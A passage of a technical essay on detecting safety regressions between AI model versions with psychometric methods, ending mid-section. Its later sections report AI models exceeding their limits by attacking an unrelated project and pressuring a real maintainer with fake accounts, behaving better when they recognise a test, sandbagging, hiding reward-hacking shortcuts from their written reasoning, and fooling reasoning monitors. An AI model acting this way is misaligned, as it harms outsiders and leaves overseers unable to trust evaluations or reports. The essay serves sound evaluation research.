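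Suppose a test has 41 prompts, all with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The old version has θ = 0 and passes each prompt 50% of the time. The new version has θ = 1 and passes each one 73% of the time. No prompt has DIF, because the difference in θ fully explains the difference in pass rates. The tester picks one prompt and matches the runs on their scores on the other 40. Among runs that scored 25, the old version's were lucky and the new version's unlucky, but luck on those 40 prompts has no effect on the remaining one. The old version's runs pass it 50% of the time and the new version's 73%, so the odds differ by a factor of 2.7 in every score band. That is 2.35 on the ETS scale, above the 1.5 needed for a large difference, and the same false result would appear for all 41 prompts.

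Matching on the full total, including the prompt under study, avoids this error when all prompts discriminate equally. But in that case it only subtracts the general change between versions from the change on that prompt, which a tester can do directly from the pass rates. Repeated runs still help estimate those rates precisely, which is how Xu and Wu and Cacioli used them.

More runs also can't reveal a prompt's discrimination, because that depends on how respondents with different trait levels perform. With two versions, each prompt has only two pass rates, and the two-parameter model can fit both by adjusting a and b. In the running example, the pass rate on self-harm prompts fell from 90% to 76.7%, or from 2.20 to 1.19 in log odds. If θ is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, a = −1.01 and b = 2.18 reproduce both rates exactly. This fit would show no DIF and would imply that these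 are odd prompts that safer models fail more often. Results from other models are needed to rule out that explanation.

### Different settings, personas and checkpoints

Changing the temperature or the system prompt makes runs differ by more than luck, but the resulting configurations are still closely related. The 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example, came from only 16 models. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent respondents such a sample is worth with the formula

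n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of configurations, m is the average number per model, and ρ is the share of the variation in θ that lies between models. Zhang and colleagues found ρ = 0.997, so for estimating θ their sample was worth

61 / (1 + 2.81 × 0.997) ≈ 16 respondents.

By the same formula, 100 temperature settings of one version are worth about one respondent.

Zhang and colleagues checked their results by refitting the statistical model with only the 16 base models. No model moved more than one place in the safety ranking, and theft remained the category with the largest shifts between languages. This is good evidence for their ranking, but it doesn't show that the estimates for individual prompts stayed stable, as a search for regressions would need.

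Treating related configurations as independent also makes false alarms more likely. If the 200 configurations in the Mantel–Haenszel example provided only as much information as 100 independent ones, the test statistic would fall from 4.82 to about 2.0, and the probability of getting a value that large by chance would rise from 3% to 15%.

System prompts can change θ much more than temperature does. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, θ typically rose by 1.69. Configurations with different system prompts therefore have real differences in θ that a DIF test can match on. The tester should give both versions the same system prompts and treat each prompt's two results as a pair. The results still describe how the two versions respond to those particular prompts, which may not resemble the ones customers write.

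Personas raise the same difficulty. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) has models answer a 44-question personality questionnaire as many different simulated people, then tests invariance between pairs of models. When the personas came from demographic details, between 16 and 22 questions, depending on the pair, had different loadings. Personas can evidently supply enough respondents for the test to find differences, but a difference in how two versions imitate a cautious person is weak evidence about how either version answers a user in distress.

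A developer, unlike an outside tester, could also use checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Trait levels probably vary more between checkpoints than between temperature settings of one model. But all the checkpoints of a version come from one training run, so an accident early in that run would affect every later checkpoint, and 50 checkpoints would not be equivalent to 50 independent models.

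### Whole generations of models

Comparing many older models with many newer ones provides genuine groups, as in the study of programming problems by Meng and colleagues, but the result is an average over the group. Suppose 20 newer models have the same general level of safety as 20 older ones. The older models pass a self-harm prompt 90% of the time, as do 19 of the newer ones, but the remaining newer model passes it only 40% of the time. The newer group's pass rate is just 2.5 points lower than the older group's, so the comparison would probably miss a serious regression in one company's release. It could also flag a prompt on which that company's model hadn't changed.

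The mix of developers may also differ between the two periods. Takayama and Shimizu analysed more than 6,000 model entries on a general knowledge test and found that related models tended to share response patterns. On questions about government and politics, for example, models derived from Mistral gave correct answers a higher average probability than other models of the same estimated ability. If the newer group contains more models from one family, a difference between families can look like a change over time.

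Comparing generations of models still helps a developer decide where to look for regressions. If many new models have become worse on a type of prompt, the developer has reason to test its own update more thoroughly on that type.

### Predicting one version from many models

Another approach needs only one new version, because the large sample consists of other models. The tester first collects results from many models and estimates the discrimination and difficulty of every prompt, a step called calibration. The new version then takes the test, and the tester estimates its θ and calculates its chance P of passing each prompt. The standardised residual compares the result X, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with that prediction:

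z = (X − P) / √(P(1 − P))

If the model had a 95% chance of passing and failed, z is −4.4. If it had a 60% chance, z is only −1.2. A single large residual is weak evidence, because a model that follows the predictions perfectly will still fail 5% of the prompts that it has a 95% chance of passing. Repeated runs or groups of related prompts are more informative. For a group, the residual is

z = (number passed − sum of P) / √(sum of P(1 − P))

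In the running example, the new version passed 46 of the 60 self-harm prompts. The number predicted from its results on the other prompts was 56.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so z = −5.4.

That residual shows a weakness that is unusual for a model this safe, but not necessarily new. Some companies' models may always have handled self-harm worse than expected from their general safety. The tester should therefore calculate the residual for the old version too. Here it was zero, because the old version passed 90% of both kinds of prompt.

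With enough runs to estimate pass rates, the comparison is simpler in log odds. If a prompt behaves alike in both versions, its log odds should change by its discrimination multiplied by the change in θ. The unexplained shift is

(new log odds − old log odds) − a(θ_new − θ_old)

The difficulty b cancels out of the comparison. The log odds fell by 1.01 on the self-harm prompts, while θ rose by 0.49 on the other prompts. With a = 1, the shift is −1.01 − 0.49 = −1.50. It would be about −1.26 with a = 0.5 and about −1.99 with a = 2.

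The discrimination affects the size of the shift but not whether there was a regression, because the pass rate fell while θ rose. A paired test with repeated runs would establish the regression without calibration. Calibration is more useful when overall safety has also changed a good deal, or when an outside tester wants to assess a new version after the company has withdrawn the old one. No published study appears to have compared these residuals for two successive versions on safety prompts.

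### Measuring the whole pattern with person-fit

Residuals show which prompts gave unexpected results. A person-fit statistic combines all of them into one measure of how improbable the whole pattern is. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes l_z as one of the most popular. Its starting point is the log-likelihood of the responses:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

This is closer to zero when the responses are more probable. The statistic then compares l with its expected value:

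l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A strongly negative l_z usually means that the model failed easy prompts and passed hard ones. Suppose a test has six easy prompts, each with P = 0.9, and four hard ones, each with P = 0.15, all discriminating equally. Three versions each pass six prompts, so they all have the same estimated θ:

| Version | Easy prompts passed | Hard prompts passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
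| A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | +1.2 |
| B | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | −0.8 |
| C | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | −2.7 |

Version C has the same total as the others but a very unusual pattern. You can't tell from the statistic whether C got worse on easy prompts, better on hard ones, or both.

Testers often compare l_z with a standard normal distribution, in which only 2.5% of values fall below −1.96. Sinharay explains that this comparison finds too few unusual patterns because the tester has to estimate θ from the same responses. This pulls the predictions towards those responses, so l_z varies less than a standard normal variable would. A corrected version, l_z*, divides by a smaller standard deviation.

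The correction matters most when the prompts have similar pass rates, as they do on many safety tests. For 1,000 equally discriminating prompts, half with P = 0.95 and half with P = 0.85, Sinharay's formula makes the corrected statistic about four times as large as the uncorrected one. An l_z of −0.5, which looks ordinary, becomes an l_z* of about −2.

Even the corrected statistic can miss a regression on harder prompts. If the new version failed ten more of the easier prompts than predicted, l_z* would fall by about 1.8, but if it failed ten more of the harder prompts, l_z* would rise by about 0.7, because models are expected to do worse on those. The residual for a 60-prompt category would detect both regressions, at about −5.9 for prompts from the easier half and −3.6 for prompts from the harder half. A developer who knows which categories matter should therefore check the residuals for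 those categories, and use person-fit as an extra check for patterns nobody anticipated.

Weak models may also have unusual response patterns for reasons unrelated to an update. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies a person-fit statistic to language models' answers to medical questions and finds improbable patterns more often among models with low estimated ability. The old version's l_z is therefore a better baseline than a fixed cutoff.

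### An audit with deliberate changes in behaviour

In a study of sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on changes they had created themselves. They used 196 prompts from HarmBench and told models that an evaluation was under way and that they should be as cautious as possible. The instructions applied to every prompt, only to the category the model normally handled worst, or only to prompts containing a trigger phrase.

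They calculated l_z for 171 unaltered models and flagged any run that fell in the lowest tenth, below −0.87. A cutoff based on the normal distribution would have been −1.28. The difference fits Sinharay's point that uncorrected l_z varies too little.

Person-fit flagged more than nine in ten of the selective changes, but only about a third of the changes that applied to every prompt, because a model made more cautious everywhere has a response pattern much like that of an ordinary, stricter model. A separate 40-prompt test caught most of these uniform changes by comparing the model's θ with its earlier value. Using both checks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected at least 94% of each kind of change.

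These figures may not carry over to real updates. Each kind of change had only about 30 runs, and all the changes came from instructions in a system prompt. The instructions made models safer on the selected prompts, whereas a regression makes them less safe. When a model starts refusing requests in its weakest category, it passes prompts it would normally fail, and l_z falls. If the model got even worse in that category, its pattern of passes and failures could look more ordinary.

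Two models with a similar θ can still get different results on many items. In the same study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of 134 models and estimated whether a 40-prompt test could distinguish the models in each pair on at least one of the eight benchmarks. For 41 pairs, they estimated that it could not do so on any of the eight benchmarks. Of these pairs, 24 were different releases or sizes from the same company. Yet the models in the 41 pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the whole collection.

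Some of those differences are noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the same models again, a typical model changed its result on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer and 25% in TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording can change the score. If the other six tests were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for roughly 320 differences. That would still leave several hundred items on which models with indistinguishable trait levels behaved differently.

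The audit also found one apparent change in a live service. A model gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items from those it had given two months earlier under the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected only 2.0% to differ through random variation, so they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. However, the typical model changed its result on 25% of these items when they retested it, so their conclusion depends on this model being unusually stable.

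### Calibrating prompts with few models

All these predictions depend on accurate estimates of each prompt's properties. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. The table gives approximate standard errors for the difficulty of a prompt with a discrimination of 1, assuming that θ and the discrimination are already known:

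| Prompt | 30 models | 192 models |
|---|---|---|
| About half of models pass | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| About 93% of models pass | 0.75 | 0.30 |

With 30 models, the uncertainty about an easy prompt is larger than many of the shifts a tester would want to find. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that 30 respondents are too few to estimate item parameters well. Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating results from the fitted statistical model and checking whether the analysis recovers the values used to generate them.

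Stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. *RIDE* (2025) reports that adding two or five models to a calibration based on 35 hardly changed how the items ranked by difficulty. But most of the data still came from the original 35 models, so the ranking was unlikely to change much.

In a more demanding split-half check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models at random into two halves, calibrated the items separately in each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Many had scored high in the first half by chance. In a small sample, an item may happen to separate the safer models perfectly from the less safe ones, and its estimated discrimination then grows without limit.

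Fonseca Rivera and colleagues addressed this with regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. They used priors, which are distributions that describe which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. The top items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, although part of the best-looking items' apparent quality is still due to luck.

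Overestimating a prompt's discrimination can create a false regression. If a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and the new version has θ = 1, a discrimination of 1 gives a 73% chance of passing, and a failure has a residual of −1.6. If the calibration overestimates the discrimination as 3, the predicted chance rises to 95% and the same failure has a residual of −4.5.

More detailed responses can partly make up for a shortage of models. For multiple-choice questions, some models output the probability they assign to the correct option. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong results reduced the error slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong results. Safety tests usually score free text, but the share of safe replies over many runs gives similar detail. Using repeated runs this way is better than counting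 each run as a respondent, because it makes each model's results more precise without inflating the number of models.

Sharing results would also help. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a public repository with results on individual items, and demonstrates its use by fitting an IRT model to three of its datasets. However, results from different testers may not be comparable. When Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards that had 22 models in common, those models tended to get higher ability estimates on one than on the other, largely because the two leaderboards recorded answers in different forms.

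### Assuming that most prompts did not change

Even with a good calibration, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce many apparent shifts by chance. Sparse Bayesian methods deal with this by assuming in advance that most prompts behave alike in both versions and a few differ substantially. *Multidimensional constructs and moderated linear and nonlinear factor analysis* (2025) describes one such assumption, the spike-and-slab prior. The "spike" covers shifts that are practically zero, and the "slab" covers a wide range of larger ones.

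Suppose a tester expects 5% of prompts to have shifted, by amounts that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One prompt has an estimated shift of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4, roughly what 80 runs of each version would give at pass rates near 80%. An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.01, but the probability that the prompt shifted is only 22%, because the tester expects so few prompts to have shifted. If the estimated shift were 1.5 instead, the probability would be 89%.

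The answer depends on what share of prompts the tester expected to shift. If it had been 20%, the probability for the first prompt would be 58%. A developer should therefore report results under several assumptions, particularly if one of them would delay the release.

The horseshoe prior has a similar effect without dividing prompts into two kinds. It pulls small shifts strongly towards zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019), a guide to statistical software, suggests it for DIF analyses with many possible shifts. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate a language's general difficulty from the shifts on particular prompts. On their main dataset, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of −0.19 under an ordinary normal prior. The horseshoe prior reduced the magnitude of that correlation to 0.08.

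*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that the methods that penalise small shifts instead can give results sensitive to the strength of the penalty, and that they don't directly provide valid p-values.

All of these methods, like those for choosing anchors, work only if most prompts have stayed the same. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) argues that this assumption is reasonable when educational testers look for questions whose properties have drifted, because usually few have. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) warns that widespread shifts are hard to distinguish from a difference in the trait itself. An update to a language model may well cause widespread shifts.

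### Keeping the calibration up to date

A calibration also becomes less accurate as models improve, because prompts that once separated safe models from unsafe ones become too easy. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, measured part of this effect on school science questions. They calibrated the questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used short tests to estimate the abilities of 322 later models. The average error was between 0.126 and 0.162, depending on test length. When they instead divided the models at random, so that both groups contained old and new ones, the error was about 0.08 to 0.12.

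That loss seems modest, but the study may underestimate it. It measured error by comparing each short test with the full set of questions. If both used the same old item parameters, as seems likely, an outdated parameter would distort both estimates and hide much of the error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need a new calibration.

Large exams already have ways of updating their items. At the English exam, Jewsbury and colleagues calibrate each quarter's results separately and use questions that appear in several quarters to put the estimates on one scale:

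θ_common = Aθ + B

After removing the shared questions that fit worst, they choose A and B so that the rest behave as similarly as possible across quarters. They then average the estimates for each question, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Over four quarters, the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes linking two versions of a public leaderboard in a similar way, using the tasks they share. An AI tester who recalibrated every quarter would have far fewer respondents, perhaps a few dozen new models.

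Averaging over time can also hide the change a safety tester is looking for. Suppose a self-harm prompt had a difficulty of −2.0 last year, with a standard error of 0.2, and −1.6 this year, with a standard error of 0.4. The weighted average is −1.92, so the prompt seems to have hardly changed. That is correct if the difference was noise, but wrong if recent models have begun to handle the prompt worse.

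With more data, the updated calibration would reflect the decline, which creates the opposite problem. If several companies' models got worse on the same self-harm prompts, the new calibration would list those prompts as difficult. Another model that failed them would then have ordinary residuals, which would hide its regression. A developer can avoid this by leaving the new version out of the calibration and checking both versions against the old item parameters as well as the updated ones.

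## When an item is flagged, has the model changed or the measurement?

A flagged prompt is one where the new version's score differed from what the analyst expected. The score depends not only on the model but also on the judge, the choice of prompts, the rule for what counts as a safe answer and the service that ran the model, so a change in any of these can look like a change in the model.

Suppose the developer in the running example repeats the self-harm test many times and the fall from 54 safe responses to 46 persists, so chance doesn't explain it. Suppose also that a shift in the balance between two traits, such as refusal and truthfulness, doesn't explain it. The developer still can't conclude that the model handles self-harm worse.

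### A judge that changed

Many judges are themselves language models run by another company, which can update them without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to detect this. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of replies. During monitoring, the current judge keeps re-scoring replies drawn at random from that set. The stored replies stay the same however the tested model behaves, so if the judge's scores move relative to the human ones, the judge must have changed. (Li calls these replies anchors, but they have nothing to do with the anchor items of a DIF test.)

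The statistical method treats each re-scoring as a bet. Li rescales the gap between the judge's score and the human score to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for exact agreement. The original judge's average gap, q, is the baseline. One bet gains if the judge has become harsher:

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap on the latest reply, and λ is the stake, which the method sets before seeing the score. A second bet, with the sign reversed, gains if the judge has become more lenient. Each bet's "wealth" starts at 1 and is multiplied by each new e.

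If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so e averages 1 and the wealth has no tendency to grow. The chance of the wealth ever reaching a level c is then at most 1/c, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets. An alarm level of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% for each bet and 10% across all ten. These limits hold however often the tester looks at the results.

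Suppose the judge and the humans agreed at first, so q = 0.5, and then an update makes the judge harsher by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap falls to 0.4. With λ = 1, each re-scoring multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so the wealth passes 100 after 49 of them. Real scores vary from reply to reply, so detection usually takes longer.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score increases the chance of a false alarm. In simulations where nothing had changed, Li found that one test used this way raised a false alarm 75% of the time on ratings of chatbot replies and 67% of the time on ratings of summaries. The betting method raised one 3% of the time on both.

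A second process monitors the model's scores for a decline. If it raises an alarm and the human-scored set triggers none within a fixed number of further items, the method attributes the decline to the model. If the human-scored set triggers an alarm before then, the method attributes the decline to the judge. Li tested this on a real change by giving the same judge stricter scoring instructions. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in all 120 on summaries.

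Detecting subtler changes requires a larger human-scored set. Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer one and ran the method on chatbot replies. The method detected the change in all 60 runs when it had 200 stored replies and one re-scoring for every five new items. With 50 stored replies and a quarter as many re-scorings, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

When the method attributes a change in scores to the judge, the model may have got worse too. It had in half of the 120 runs on chatbot replies, and the method still attributed the change to the judge in 53 of those 60. Li designed it that way because scores from a changed judge can't establish that the model has declined. A developer who took the result to mean that the model was fine would have missed a real regression in all 53 runs. Li also didn't test the method on safety ratings, and it pools all topics, so it would be slower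 to detect a judge that had changed only on self-harm.

A developer comparing two versions once can use a simpler check: store both versions' replies and score them all with the same judge on the same day. That rules out drift, but an unchanged judge can still score the new version's replies wrongly because of their style. Suppose the new version still answers 54 of the 60 self-harm prompts safely but discusses the user's feelings in more detail, and the judge wrongly fails 15% of those safe replies. The count would fall to about 46, enough to produce the whole apparent regression, and Li's method would raise no alarm about the judge. To catch the error, people would have to read the replies, 120 for one run of each version, without knowing which version produced them.

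### A test with only one right answer

The choice of test items can make a change in a model's habits look like a loss of ability. In 2023, for example, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the newer version had mostly changed its default answer.

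Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and accuracy fell by less, from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, so 51% fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the June version. The March version's 84% fits their account less well, which suggests that some of the decline was real.

Scoring computer code raised a similar problem. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, describes how the newer versions' code at first seemed less likely to run, but did better once superficial formatting was corrected.

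Many safety tests resemble the original list of primes, because refusal is the right response to every item. Suppose the two versions refuse requests at these rates:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 30% |
| New version | 90% | 5% |

A test made up of harmful requests would show a regression of 5 points. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer, gives a different view. Its measure of the ability is

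d′ = z(harmful refused) − z(harmless refused)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For the old version d′ is 1.64 + 0.52 = 2.17 (after rounding), and for the new version it is 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.93. The new version is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but less inclined to refuse either.

To check for this, a tester can add a harmless counterpart to each flagged prompt, as Weidener and colleagues did for protein design. A changed default can still be harmful. The new version in the table helps with harmful requests twice as often as the old one, and its better d′ doesn't reduce the harm that results. The measure is useful mainly for deciding what to fix.

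### A new definition of a safe answer

Developers sometimes change a model's behaviour on purpose, and a scoring rule written for the old behaviour then marks the intended answers as failures. This may explain part of the fall in advice safety that Keeman and Keeman found between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini.

A tester can check by scoring both versions' replies under both rules. Suppose a test has 100 questions about medication. The old rule requires the model to refer the user to a doctor, and the new rule also accepts accurate general information with a warning, but fails a bare referral. These are the numbers of replies that pass:

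| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 90 | 70 |
| New rule | 62 | 88 |

Each version does better under the rule its developer was using at the time, which is what an intended change would produce. If the new version had also scored lower than the old one under the new rule, the policy change could not explain the decline.

This explanation is credible only if the developer wrote the new rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer could excuse almost any regression by saying it was intended. Outside testers often can't check the timing, because they don't know what the developer's internal policy was when training began.

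An intended change can also do harm. Scoring under two rules can't show which rule is better for a distressed person asking about a dose. Clinicians would have to judge that from the replies.

### A version that recognises the test

When a model recognises tests, improvements are hard to interpret. The clearest case involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

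Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, all newer than Mythos 5.

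The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would produce the same fall in attacks as a model that had become safer. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the fall.

Some arithmetic shows how much recognition this would take. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and attacks at a rate a when it doesn't. If it recognises the test in a share r of runs, the observed rate is

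(1 − r) × a

If Opus 5's attack rate were still 60% in situations it didn't recognise as tests, r would have to be about 98% to produce the observed 1%. But if r were 90%, the attack rate in those situations would be 10%, which would still be alarming. A model's written reasoning isn't enough to determine r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a simulation can also make a version look worse than it is. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody could be hurt. In the same scenarios, the attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the target was real. Its attacks still went outside the limits of the exercise, and recognising the simulation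 doesn't excuse that.

Growing ability may also explain some of that rise. When GPT-5.5 held back, it did so mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, whereas Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked in only 8% of runs, but like GPT-5.5 it gave practical obstacles as its main reason for holding back, and in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its text-processing limit before the exercise was over. A low attack rate may therefore reflect a lack of skill or time, and a more capable successor could attack more often without being more willing to.

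A tester can investigate what a model believes is real by changing the evidence it sees. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident from just before the attack, editing Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Mistaking the maintainer for part of a simulation is therefore a poor explanation for the attack.

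The method is less informative about the newer models. Insisting that a target is real may itself make a model suspect that its conduct is being tested, and the researchers think such suspicion partly explains why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay.

Another check is to use more realistic tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real usage data. If a newer version still did better in scenarios like these, its ability to recognise tests would be a much weaker explanation for the advantage.

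Anthropic has some evidence that part of the improvement is real. It simulated a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. In a separate experiment, additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning Anthropic had found in the incident. Both this work and AISI's point to an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the scenario, as the difference between 30% and 1% shows.

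### Practice on published prompts

A new version may also do better because its training data contained the test. Many safety prompts are public, and a model trained on them can learn to refuse those particular requests without becoming safer in general.

A model that has learned a test's prompts can produce false flags as well as false improvements. If the new version has learned most of the prompts, a DIF analysis may flag the unpublished ones, even though its behaviour on them hasn't changed.

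Testing both versions on paraphrases helps to detect memorised prompts, as it does with anchor items. Prompts written after the new version's training ended are a stronger check, but only if both versions are tested on them, because the new prompts may be harder than the old ones.

### Shortcuts that no longer show

As with GPT-6 Astra, a judge that reads a model's written reasoning may find less misconduct simply because the model mentions less of it.

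Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which this happened. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the training reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

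If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | +310% |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |

A tester who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any released model, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

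The remedy is to score what the model did, for instance by checking its files and the messages it sent, and compare that score with one based on its reasoning. If only the reasoning-based score improves, the model has probably become less open. Greater openness can cause a false alarm, because a version that admits more of its shortcuts will look worse to a judge that reads the reasoning.

Misleading reasoning can hide harmful behaviour from a monitor, just as silence can. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning by running them on the record of Mythos 5's package upload. They classed the attack as harmless because the model had described the environment as simulated in its reasoning.

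### One name for two systems

Two tests of "the same model" may also have measured different systems. One common reason is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A developer may test the full-precision model and release a compressed one.

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) compressed several downloadable models to different degrees and changed nothing else. The compressed models still refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But a judge model found stereotypes in 24% to 27% of open-ended answers, in all eight languages tested. The narrow range suggests that the degree of compression made little difference, and Ferrara doesn't claim that more compression reliably makes a model more biased. These figures are better evidence that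 short tests miss stereotypes than that compression creates them.

These findings show that passing a refusal test is weak evidence of how a model will answer open-ended questions, so a tester needs to check both refusals and open-ended answers on the version that users receive. A label may not be enough to identify that version. In the cases Ferrara examined, the stated precision understated the amount of compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

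Routing can cause a similar problem. Several companies may host the same downloadable model with different compression, system prompts or filters, and an intermediary service may send each request to whichever host is cheapest or least busy. A tester who reached one host in March and another in June could mistake the difference between hosts for an update to the model. Weidener and colleagues suspected that the service they used had a similar effect on their results for Claude.

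The model behind a name can change as well. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* compares several companies' naming systems. Anthropic's dated model names each refer to one fixed version, whereas Google also offers "latest" names that move to a new version when one becomes available. If a tester records only a "latest" name, nobody can later tell which version produced the results. A fixed name helps but doesn't guarantee that the surrounding service has stayed the same.

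A tester can separate these causes from a change in the model by alternating requests between the two versions over the same few hours and recording the exact model name, host and settings for each request. If the model is downloadable, the tester can also run both versions at full precision on one computer. If the item is no longer flagged there, the cause was how the hosts served the model.

### Which explanation to check first

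A tester should first confirm which systems produced the replies, because if one was the wrong system, all the later checks would examine the wrong replies. The judge and the scoring rule come next, since checking them requires only the stored replies. Checking the choice of prompts means writing new ones and running both versions again. Comparing actions with reasoning requires detailed records, which a tester of a commercial model may not have. Recognition comes last because no existing check can fully rule it out.

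Every one of these faults can also hide a real regression:

| Order | Possible fault | How it can hide a regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serving | The tester reaches a careful configuration, but customers get a worse one |
| 2 | Judge | The judge becomes more lenient as the model gets worse |
| 3 | Scoring rule | A new rule counts the worse answers as safe |
| 4 | Choice of prompts | The new version refuses more of everything, or has learned the published prompts |
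| 5 | Visibility | The model stops mentioning misconduct that the judge looks for |
| 6 | Recognition | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |

An analyst who investigates only the flagged prompts will rule out some false regressions but won't find any hidden ones. Applying the same checks to a random sample of unflagged prompts would make the investigation less one-sided.

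## What would a sound check before release require?

In a sound check, the developer would first decide how large a loss it will accept on each kind of behaviour. It would then run both versions on enough prompts to detect a loss of that size, test for losses in each category and then on each prompt, and read the replies behind the results. Setting the limit first matters because a developer who has already seen the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them.

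### Decisions to make before testing

The tolerance for each category should reflect the harm an unsafe reply could do. A developer might accept a 5-point fall on gore but only a 1-point fall on self-harm.

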